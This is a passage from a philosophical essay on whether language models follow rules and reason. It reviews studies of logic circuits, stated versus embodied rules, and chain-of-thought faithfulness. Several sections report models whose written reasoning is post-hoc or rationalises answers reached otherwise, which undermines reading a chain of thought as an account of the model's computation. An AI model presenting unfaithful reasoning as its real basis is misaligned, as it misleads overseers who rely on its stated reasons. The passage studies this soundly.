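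This is strong evidence that these heads carry the difference between one question and the other in this model, but weaker evidence that they apply a rule for "or". Hong and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B only on problems with "or", so it could have found the rule that ends in the right letter and then picked whichever letter in it was true, without responding to the word "or". That shortcut would fail with "and". If A *and* B implies C, and B is false, the proof should begin with B, because its being false is what matters. The researchers did find heads in the 27-billion-parameter model that attend to "and" and "or", and when they exchanged the two words, these heads strongly affected the model's preference. So the larger model has something that responds to the logical word, although the analysis of that model is only partial.

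### Eleven kinds of problem

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) took this further with eleven kinds of logical expression, in problems that needed one or two steps. A prompt might state that A is true and B is false, and ask for the value of "not A or not B". The model had to answer "True" or "False" immediately. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen3.

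At each layer, they replaced the activity at one part of the prompt with an average, which removed most of the information there. Removing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, removing the logical expression in the middle layers, and removing the question in the late layers. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so the models were not simply processing the prompt from left to right through successive layers. The facts still mattered in the late layers, and they tended to matter more in harder problems (average correlation 0.45).

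The study extends and revises the earlier picture. Chen and colleagues sort heads into three kinds: those that mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, those that gather information within a part, and those that retrieve the facts. When they averaged out the leading heads of all three kinds in Qwen3-14B, its accuracy fell from 94.8 to as low as 53 per cent, close to guessing. Averaging out other heads chosen at random did no harm. The results were much less clear in the other model families. Mistral's accuracy also dropped when the researchers disabled random heads, and in Llama the three kinds were hard to tell apart.

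The two studies also differ about the units that process information between the attention steps. Hong and colleagues found that most of these had little effect, while Chen and colleagues found that they mattered, in the same order of stages as the attention heads. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model that has to begin its proof with "A" can copy the letter from the prompt, which attention heads do well, but a model that has to give the value of "not A or not B" must work it out. Chen and colleagues can tell when these units matter but not what they compute, so the step that most resembles applying a rule of logic may still be unexplained.

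### Do the circuits amount to tacit knowledge?

The logic problems satisfy Davies's first constraint as easily as the prompts about Paris do, since the letters and truth values stand for something in the ordinary way. They also meet his requirement of a shared property without much difficulty. The word "or" has the same embedding in every prompt, and Chen and colleagues assigned the letters at random, so the models could not have relied on particular letters.

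Causal systematicity is harder to establish. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse the same rule-locating and decision heads later in the proof, when they have to find the rule a second time. This is good evidence of a common cause, but the steps have in common that they find the rule or fact that bears on a question, which someone with a reference book could do for any sort of rule.

Qwen3-14B's accuracy gives a reason to doubt that it has a single mechanism for each logical word. When the facts came first, it correctly answered 98 per cent of questions based on expressions like "A and B" and all of those based on expressions like "not A or not B". So it seems to handle both "and" and "not". But it correctly answered only 54 per cent of questions based on "A and not A", which is false whatever A is. A system with one mechanism for "and" and another for "not" should be able to combine them. Perhaps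 it has both and something interferes with them here. The study can't show whether this is so, because Chen and colleagues analysed only problems for which a model answered both the original and an altered version correctly. Llama and Mistral did this for 35 to 40 per cent of the problems, and random guessing would achieve 25 per cent.

The component must also be specific to the pattern of inference. Disabling it may disrupt every inference of that form, but so would cutting the computer's power. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied models that write out their deductions, and found that about 3 per cent of the heads largely control each decision about which premise or rule to use next. Disabling these heads sharply reduced performance on logic problems, while disabling as many random ones had little effect.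 But it also somewhat reduced performance on a test of general knowledge, by an amount that varied between models. As Méloux and colleagues showed with XOR, more than one description of a mechanism may also pass the same tests.

Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that some models have tacit knowledge of how to find the relevant rule and facts. The evidence that they have tacit knowledge of rules for "and" and "or" is weaker, and Davies's remark about approximate truth fits that case well.

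### From the part to the whole

Even if researchers found a circuit that met all of Davies's constraints for modus ponens, and everyone agreed to call what it does inferring, it wouldn't follow that the model infers. Some descriptions carry over from a part to the whole and others don't. A person digests food because her gut does, but she doesn't divide in two because her cells do. Likewise, if Ana's visual system infers a bump from the shading, Ana herself has not made that inference, so she hasn't reasoned badly if the disc is really flat.

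The best argument for attributing the circuit's inference to the whole model starts from the student. When she concludes that the streets are wet, groups of neurons carry out the process, and no group of neurons is the student. If this disqualified her, nobody would ever infer anything. What makes the inference hers must be how those neurons are connected with the rest of her, so that she accepts the premises and can state the conclusion and act on it. A logic circuit in a language model takes in what the prompt states and produces the model's answer, so it is not isolated as the early stages of vision are. Hong and colleagues also found that their models do little with the facts until they reach the question. The facts therefore remain available for any question, rather like Stich's promiscuous beliefs. If the circuit connects everything the model has been told with everything it goes on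 to answer, it is hard to see what else the whole model would have to do to infer.

The best argument against attributing the circuit's inference to the whole model is that a component can control a system's output even if the rest of the system can't influence that component. The student's inference is hers partly because other things she knows can stop it. Ana's visual system determines what she sees, but what she knows can't make the disc stop looking like a bump. If the circuit is equally isolated, the model contains something that infers but does not itself infer.

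*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports a result that makes it harder to identify a model with one of its circuits. When researchers disabled three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B, a model that processes images as well as text, its direct answers to problems about abstract relations fell to chance. But when the same damaged model wrote out its reasoning first, it got every answer right, so the three heads alone did not account for the ability. If a model can reach the same answer by separate routes, a fact about one route doesn't necessarily describe how the model reasons.

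The argument for crossing the gap seems right that the part must be properly connected to the rest. But it assumes that language models have that connection, which can be tested. Suppose the prompt states that A or B implies C and that A is true, and then adds that the rule about C was a misprint. If the circuit still selected A, it would be as isolated as the system that sees bumps. If other parts of the network responded to the correction by suppressing the circuit, and did so for many kinds of correction in many different words, the case for calling the inference the model's own would be much stronger. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues used prompts like this.

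## A rule written in the prompt and a rule held in the weights

Suppose a user types "From P and 'if P, then Q', conclude Q" at the top of a prompt, followed by the two sentences about the rain. The instruction adds a sentence to the prompt, just as writing down C added a sentence to Achilles' notebook. Whether the model then outputs "So the streets are wet" depends on its weights.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) compares explaining a method in the prompt with building it into a model's weights. The test puzzles describe people swapping objects, and the model has to work out who ends up with what. When the prompt explained the method, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 38 per cent of the puzzles with three objects, where guessing would solve 33 per cent. With five objects it solved 14 per cent, which is worse than guessing. An AI agent then built the method into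 the network by adding units and attention heads whose weights it worked out without training on puzzles. It did this five times, and the resulting models solved about 99 per cent of new puzzles on average.

Explaining a method in the prompt sometimes helps. On puzzles about who is lying, it raised the same model's accuracy from 77 to 84 per cent. The model could already solve most of these puzzles by writing out its reasoning, so it presumably already had the ability it needed to apply the explanation.

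### Stated, exemplified and embodied rules

A model follows a rule stated in its prompt only if changing the stated rule would change what the model does. If it adds correctly when given instructions for adding, it may just be adding as it would have without them.

A prompt can also convey a rule through examples, such as the pairs 1–3, 2–5 and 3–7, which a model continues with 4–9. These three pairs fit "double the number and add one", but they also fit "list the odd primes in order", which would pair 4 with 11, so Kripke's question arises within a single prompt. Asking about 10 would separate these two rules, since one gives 21 and the other 31, but other rules would still fit. Following a rule given by examples means at least continuing them as the person who chose them would, and continuing them differently if further examples require it.

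*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a case in which the examples contradict what the model learned in training. The prompt contains sums such as 4 + 3 = 8 and 3 + 2 = 6, and models learn to add the extra 1 to a new sum. The researchers chose test sums that the model could not get right by copying an earlier answer, so it has to combine its trained ability to add with a change it picked up from the prompt.

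An embodied rule need not appear in any text. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent also built a procedure for addition into ten models. The agent could run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all ten got every test sum right up to 30 digits. Each model can still give a wrong answer when the digits add up to 9 in five to eight columns in a row, depending on the model. A carry from the right passes through every such column, as happens repeatedly in 55,555 + 44,445. In random sums, a run of five starts at a given column only about once in 100,000 times, so the test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

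These models compute something like quus. We can call the exceptions errors because the agent was trying to build addition. But they are errors in the agent's design, and nothing suggests that the models treat them as their own errors. The models are guided by a rule, but that is not enough to count as accepting it.

### Adding with instructions

In the most detailed test of stated rules, Barman and colleagues gave models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit. The model adds the last digits and any carry, writes the new digit in front of those it has already written, removes the last digit from each number, and repeats with what is left. For 95 + 17, it adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 9, 1 and the carry, writes 1 in front of the 2, and puts the last carry in front of that, which gives 112. In the prompt, they asked for a record of every step, followed by the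 sum.

There were 100 sums of each length. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent right at 5 digits and 39 per cent at 35. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero over the same range, and the smaller models were below 5 per cent by 25 digits. At 5 digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the procedure. An appendix to the paper reports no correct execution, even under lenient scoring, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. On either count, most of the correct sums did not come from carrying out the rule.

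Qwen3-32B's record for 55,900 + 40,560 shows what went wrong:

| Digits left in the first number | Digits left in the second | Sum so far, by the rule | Sum so far, as Qwen3-32B wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55900 | 40560 | – | – |
| 5590 | 4056 | 0 | 0 |
| 559 | 405 | 60 | 00 |
| 55 | 40 | 460 | 000 |
| 5 | 4 | 6460 | 0000 |
| – | – | 96460 | 00000 |

The model then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all its sums, it removed digits correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but it got the carry right only about half the time, no better than if it had always written the same carry. It got the new digit right 14 per cent of the time. The answers must have come from something other than these steps, most likely an ability to add that the model had before it read the instructions.

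The instructions still helped. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 39 per cent of the sums right when given the procedure, 26 per cent when asked only for the answer, and 14 per cent when asked to work step by step in its own way. Perhaps rewriting the numbers with fewer and fewer digits helped it match up the columns. If so, the stated rule influenced the answer even though the model didn't follow it.

### Points on a line and Janet's eggs

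Barman and colleagues also gave models 500 yes-or-no questions in geometry, each with the criterion for answering it. For example, three points lie on a line if the step from the first to the third is a multiple of the step from the first to the second. Llama-3.1-70B answered 80 per cent correctly, and 69 per cent with sound working. For OLMo-2-32B the figures were 57 and 18 per cent. Because guessing is right half the time on such questions, a correct answer is poor evidence that a model applied the criterion. The two larger Qwen models answered only 62 and 66 per cent correctly, but nearly all their correct answers had sound working, so they usually reached those answers by the stated rule.

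In another test, models had to extract a rule from a word problem. For example, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express her income as (a − b − c)d, then use its own formula for a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them for tests, and sells the rest for $17 each. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved about nine in ten of the second problems directly. When they used their own formulas, Qwen3-32B solved 87 per cent and Qwen3-8B solved 72 per cent.

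When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score with its own formulas fell from 87 to 44 per cent, though it found the formula just as well. The drop seems to come from difficulty calculating with large numbers, because the model scored only 45 per cent in a control that gave it the values of the variables and did not require it to use a formula.

### Slips, limits and missing rules

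Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not fully learned to form abstractions or to apply a rule repeatedly to its own results. They argue that a system with the rule for addition should extend it to longer numbers, or at worst get gradually less accurate as its memory runs short. They think the plus/quus problem predicts a sudden collapse in accuracy. But Kripke's argument doesn't predict any particular answers. It applies equally to someone who answers 125 and someone who answers 5, and it would also apply to a model that added perfectly at every length.

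We would also expect a gradual decline from a system that has a rule but sometimes makes mistakes in applying it. If Qwen3-32B had the same chance of an error at every digit, its 90 per cent accuracy at 5 digits would fall to 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, at 35 digits. Its actual accuracy there is 39 per cent, only a little lower. On the same assumption, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy would fall from 82 per cent to 25 per cent, so its actual fall to zero needs another explanation.

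People would probably do worse with longer numbers too. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a philosopher's blog post, notes that a nine-year-old can pass a multiplication exam without having to multiply a six-digit number by an eight-digit one, and says that adults would probably make mistakes or lose patience with very long numbers. The post offers no data on this, but it seems right that we don't judge whether a child can multiply by giving her the longest problems we can think of.

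The collapse is much more dramatic in models that Barman and colleagues trained themselves, on sums up to a fixed length:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |

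A constant rate of slips could not cut a model's accuracy from 76 per cent to zero when the numbers grow by only a digit or two. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar result for a network of a different design, which learned to add five-digit numbers perfectly but got few or no sums right with longer numbers when it had to answer directly.

The last row of the table suggests part of the explanation. The markers show which digits belong in the same column, but not how to carry. According to the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), the usual ways of encoding positions work badly at distances not seen in training. So some of these models may have failed to find the right digits, as someone who can add might fail when the figures are badly smudged. Barman and colleagues accept that their tests don't fully separate reading long numbers from adding them. They also regard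 the markers as support for their view, because they supply something that the examples alone did not. That is a fair point, but it would count against learning from examples in general, since a child also brings more to the lesson than the sums on the page.

A model can also have an ability that a particular test doesn't bring out. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 98.4 per cent of additions right at its maximum reasoning setting and 76.6 per cent at its minimum, so we can't conclude from the lower score that GPT-5 lacks the rule. Barman and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, so their results may underestimate what those models can do.

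### Larger models, with and without tools

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked larger models for sums of up to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Most of their mistakes were of two kinds. Either the model had shifted one number sideways, or it had carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These accounted for 63 per cent of GPT-5's mistakes, 88 per cent of Claude's and 92 per cent of Gemini's. By Kripke's test, this favours saying that the models add, because their wrong answers look like slips in a procedure we share.

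Some of the errors have a less human cause. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it receives digits in groups of three and other numbers end with a shorter group.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program and got nearly every sum right. Its few mistakes came from not using the program or from miscopying the result. The software that ran the program did the adding, and the model only had to use it and report the result. People use calculators in the same way, which doesn't show that they can't add.

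In May 2025, no model could multiply two nine-digit numbers on *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test. According to an update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right in June 2026, including the nine-digit ones. The write-up does not specify whether any of them ran code.

Long procedures in the prompt are still hard for open models, including large ones. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models lists of simple calculations, each using earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63 per cent with 5 steps to 20 per cent with 95. Some models, including gpt-oss-120b, lost more than 55 percentage points.

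The same model did much better under other conditions. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had it carry out MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a short code. Software did the arithmetic, while the model had to call 196 steps in order and copy four long numbers from each step to the next. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code were exactly right, which corresponds to about 99.75 per cent accuracy per step. Another 71 runs produced no code, some because the researchers had stopped them. Success collapsed when the model no longer had access to its earlier reasoning. The model can therefore follow a long stated rule, but its success depends on details of the set-up unrelated to the rule.

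### When the prompt and the habit disagree

In most of these tests, the stated rule and the model's trained habits lead to the same right answer, so the answer can't show which of them produced it. A better test makes them lead to different answers. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over. A model that adds in base 10 out of habit will output 62. In 2023 Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much less accurate in base 9 than in base 10. More recent models can do such tasks at least sometimes. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints responses in which models correctly work out that 66 + 50 is 146 in base 7. Sometimes they use the old habit to follow the new rule, by converting the numbers to base 10, adding 48 and 35, and converting the result back.

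Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, created a sharper conflict. They gave models short computer programs along with formal rules for running them. In one version the rules swapped familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. In another, the symbols came from a script that models have rarely seen. The models had to work out what each program's variables would be at the end:

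| | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary models, writing out steps | 65–78% | 2–8% | 27–56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99–100% | 79% | 94–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99–100% | 97–98% | 94–100% |

The ordinary models did far better with strange symbols than with familiar ones whose meanings had changed, so the main obstacle was the old meaning, not the rules themselves. Most models were almost perfect at matching rules with plain English descriptions, even when the meanings were swapped, so like the Tortoise, they could identify what a rule said and still not apply it.

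Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always followed the stated rules in these short programs. In much more complicated ones, its accuracy fell from 69 per cent when the operators had their usual meanings to between 26 and 39 per cent when the meanings were swapped. A low score doesn't prove that a model has reverted to the usual meanings, because it may just have lost track of the program. We would need to check whether its wrong answers are the ones the program would give if "+" still meant addition.

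A departure from a stated rule may also be deliberate. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 30 questions about logic and circuits, about seven of which redefined a term. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro got 86 per cent of the redefinitions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 71 per cent, so each model made only one or two mistakes. One prompt defined a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the definition of an AND gate. Claude rejected this definition and used the standard one. Thota and colleagues count this as an error, but an engineer might well have taken the definition for a misprint.

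Stated rules can conflict with examples in the prompt too. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". When completing sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray", the model then gave the substitute word (here "letter") an average probability of 59 per cent, up from zero. But when the instruction was followed by a single sentence that used "mouse" normally, the model preferred "mouse" again. Without the instruction, that sentence had almost no effect. This shows that the model was not treating the redefinition as fixed, though it need not be disobedience, since people also use later remarks to work out what an instruction meant.

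Even when the model follows the rule stated in the prompt, it does so because of its weights. Training has disposed it to treat "+" as addition and also to do what prompts ask, and in these experiments the two dispositions compete. Similarly, a British driver in France keeps to the right because that is the rule there, but she may drift to the left when she is tired. We still say that she follows the French rule, because she would drive differently if the law changed, and because she regards drifting as a mistake and corrects it.

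We could look for the same signs in a model. Changing the definition of "+" halfway through a task would show whether its answers depend on the definition. We could also ask it to check its finished work against the definition, without hinting that anything is wrong. If it corrected the lines where it had mistakenly used ordinary addition, and no others, it would have the openness to correction that Broome requires of a rule-follower. A model that simply defers when someone questions its work would also change correct lines.

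## Reasoning written out step by step by a language model

Many of the models in those tests did better when they wrote out their working. In 2022 researchers found that they could improve a language model's answers by showing it worked examples, or just by telling it to think step by step. They call the text a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained models, called reasoning models, to write such text without being told to.

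Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe how the training works. The network first learns to predict detailed solutions written by people, which teaches it the format. It then writes its own solutions, and training makes the good ones more likely. People can rank the solutions, as with ordinary chatbots, or software can check the results in mathematics and programming. If the software checks only the final answer, then when that answer is correct, training also makes every step before it more likely, whether or not the step helped produce the answer.

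Of the machines considered so far, a language model that writes out its reasoning looks the most like the student. The premises are in the text, and a later line can cite an earlier one. The model sometimes writes that an earlier line was wrong and starts again from there. It also writes "therefore", the word that marks a rich inferential transition for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. The whole system produces this chain of steps, whereas with the logic circuits an isolated part was responsible. Kempt and Lavie add that transformers can solve a strictly larger class of problems if they write intermediate steps than if they must answer at once, so for some problems the writing is essential.

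### Between the lines

Suppose a model writes "It rained. If it rained, the streets are wet. So the streets are wet." The rule by which the network reached the last sentence is not in the text. The model could add that the first two claims support the third, which would put Boghossian's "taking" into words. But that sentence would only be another premise, like the C that Achilles writes in his notebook in Carroll's dialogue, and the model would still have to get from the premises to the conclusion.

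However long a chain of thought is, each line depends on a transition that isn't written down. The chain therefore can't replace the dispositions and mechanisms of the earlier cases. It divides the task into smaller steps and records the results. That may be enough for reasoning, since a student doing long multiplication doesn't justify each small step either. But her written working is part of her reasoning only if she reaches the later lines because of the earlier ones. The corresponding property of a chain of thought is its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer.

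### Changing the middle step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, make the question precise with two-step sums. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The question 2 × 9 − 19 leads to the middle step 18 − 19, which leads to the answer 96. Let f₁ be the correct step from a question *q* to a middle step, f₂ the correct step from a middle step *m* to an answer, and g(*q*, *m*) the answer that the network gives when its text contains both. There are two extremes:

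- Stepwise reasoning: g(*q*, *m*) = f₂(*m*) for every *q* and *m*. The answer depends only on the written middle step.
- Skip-step reasoning: g(*q*, *m*) = f₂(f₁(*q*)) for every *q* and *m*. The answer depends only on the question.

To tell them apart, we can change 18 to 50 and see what the network does next:

| Text so far | Stepwise answer | Skip-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → | 96 | 96 |
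| 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → | 31 | 96 |

The answers in the first row are the same, so correct working never shows which kind of reasoning produced it.

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on two million such chains. When the chains contained no mistakes, going by the middle step and going by the question both fitted every example, much as plus and quus fit every sum that Ana has done. But the networks learned to go by the middle step, probably because this takes one operation instead of two. The researchers then replaced some of the middle numbers in the training text with random ones. The networks still went by the middle step unless the share of errors exceeded a critical level, in which case they came to rely on the question.

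A network trained on data with errors in 10 per cent of the middle steps and 1 per cent of the questions at first used the middle step to reach its answer, but later skipped it. Between these two stages, whenever the question and the middle step disagreed, it gave all 97 possible answers nearly the same probability. Wang and colleagues see this as the beginning of self-checking. If so, the checking is crude, because anyone who noticed the mismatch in the example would still think the answer was probably 31 or 96.

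A careful person would be at neither extreme, because she would see that 50 is wrong, cross it out and arrive at 96. So when a large model gives the same answer after its working is changed, it may have ignored the altered step or corrected it, and we have to look at what it writes next to find out. Skip-step reasoning isn't necessarily a failure to infer, either. A student who does the sum in her head and then writes the line her teacher wants to see has made an inference, but not by means of what she wrote.

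### Answers that come before the reasons

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether they could predict the answers of five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families before the models wrote out any reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step" and used them to predict its eventual answer. They scored the predictions by how often a random "yes" case ranked above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were 0.988 or higher for questions about anachronisms, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction, where writing out steps helped the most.

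When Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, the models often gave that answer, and their reasoning changed to suit it. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar when models decided whether to use a software tool. Pushing the activations reversed 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often rationalised the new decision.

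Predicting an answer does not show that the model has already reached it, though. A teacher who knows a good student's dispositions may know what she will conclude before she has read the question. The pushing experiment is not decisive either, because Cox and colleagues kept pushing at every token the model wrote. It shows only that the direction they found affects the answer at some point, perhaps while the model is writing. Their simpler test is more convincing. When they replaced the whole chain of reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than a fifth of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task.

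Probes can also detect the answer a model is about to name rather than one it has decided on. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined the moment just before a model names a candidate that it will later reject. In Qwen3.5-4B, their probe identified the upcoming candidate 97 per cent of the time, but the final answer only 22 per cent of the time, where chance was 19 per cent. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. This effect can't account for the results at the colon, where no answer is imminent. In Qwen3-8B, however, with different questions and a different probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate.

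Difficulty seems to matter a great deal. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared a probe with a second model that read the chain so far and reported whether it had reached an answer. They also cut the chain off early and made the original model choose an answer. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate long before the second model could find an answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model improved almost in step for DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-OSS fell between these two patterns. Expressions of sudden doubt or insight occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading shifted considerably, which suggests that they aren't just for show.

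On easy questions, people would also produce their reasons after the answer, for example if they had to justify in writing that Paris is the capital of France. But in one case a decision formed very late. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that a probe scored at most 0.68, about as well as a prediction from the text alone, until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and 0.976 at the end.

### Steps that make no difference

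In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual steps affect a model's answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked the model for its final result immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, then averaged the two effects. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80 in the first test and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the second, the step scores 0.15.

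On competition mathematics, nearly 60 per cent of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were checks of the model's own work. In one example the check was correct, but when the researchers altered the numbers before it, the model followed the altered numbers rather than the check.

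The method probably underrates early steps. Near the start of a long problem, a model that has to answer at once will probably be wrong whatever the last step contained. A step that lays out how to solve the problem can therefore score close to zero even if everything later depends on it. Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and found that accuracy barely fell. But the model wrote the remaining steps after seeing the deleted ones, and might never have written them otherwise.

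Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this difficulty. They stopped small Qwen3 models after every step, let them continue 50 times, and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and its chance of reaching that answer didn't change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. Steps with such large effects were rare, but solutions to the hardest problems almost always had at least one. Other models that read the solutions were poor at identifying these steps, especially when the final answer was correct.

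Du and colleagues also report that in the smallest model, the share of solutions that were more likely than not to succeed from the first step rose from 24 to 61 per cent when reasoning mode was switched on. They infer that the model had in effect solved these problems before it began to write. That doesn't follow, because they estimated the chances by letting it write the rest of the solution. A good student will probably get a routine problem right too, even though she hasn't yet solved it when she sits down.

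A chain of thought can improve a model's answers without expressing any reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain. Each dot gives the network another round of computation, so the extra time may be what helps. In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. These results don't show that chains never express reasoning.

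### Where the text does the work

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. The table gives the share of deletions that changed the answer, for judging whether a film review is positive and for school mathematics:

| Model | Film reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 40% | 91% |
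| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 54% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17% | 1% |

The most instructive model is Kimi-K2.5, which solved 2 per cent of the mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96 per cent when it wrote out steps. It can't have had the answers before it wrote the steps, yet deleting a sentence from them almost never changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding and conclude that the particular steps are arbitrary. A less drastic explanation is that the model could work out the missing step again from the others. If someone rubs out 18 in the student's sum, she will still get the right answer, but we would not say that her working played no part in it. A fairer test is to change 18 to 50 and see whether her answer changes.

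They attribute the high figures for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning, which rewards good solutions. But they also cite a study in which rewarding only correct answers made models 10 to 14 points less faithful, and xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4. The cause of the differences is therefore unclear. The evidence that written steps matter is strongest where a problem is too hard to answer at once, as in the MD5 runs, which failed without the earlier reasoning.

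Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that critical findings from 2025 reflected a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He was responding to Apple researchers' finding that accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles, which is a separate question from whether the written reasoning produces the answer. Other researchers also accept that results from small open models may not hold for the newest ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. The sentences that Basu and Chakraborty deleted from GPT-5.4's responses may therefore not be the reasoning that produced its answers.

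### Proofs and proof checkers

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry, in a single attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus also produces mathematical proofs, using Lean, a program that checks whether every line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by permitted rules.

Lean checks that every line of a proof conforms to the rules, but not why anyone wrote it. A proof's validity does not depend on whether it came from a mathematician or a random number generator. A checker can therefore hide how poor the source is. Suppose a system guesses each line of a 200-line proof with a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and Lean rejects every wrong guess. After about 20,000 guesses the result will be a complete, valid proof, but only Lean will have responded to the logical relations between its lines.

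A proof that a model writes without the help of a tool such as Lean is better evidence about the model. If each of 200 lines had a 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole proof would be right only 13 per cent of the time. A long and correct proof of something nobody had proved before can't come from a table of stored answers, and it is very unlikely to come from a process that ignores whether one line follows from another. Bubeck says that the unit distance proof was of this kind, and that the model reasoned without Lean, as a person would.

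This is good evidence that something in the model is guided by the relations between claims. It doesn't show whether that guidance came from the written steps or from unwritten computation. OpenAI published only a summary of the chain of thought, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so nobody outside the company can test the effect of altering a step.

### A mathematician who might mean quus

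In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) use Kripke's example to argue that proofs by language models can never provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. A model trained on finitely many examples may have learned that 2 + 2 = 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where the answer is 5. Past success can't rule this out, so we can have at most a high probability that the proof is correct, as with a test that shows a number is almost certainly prime.

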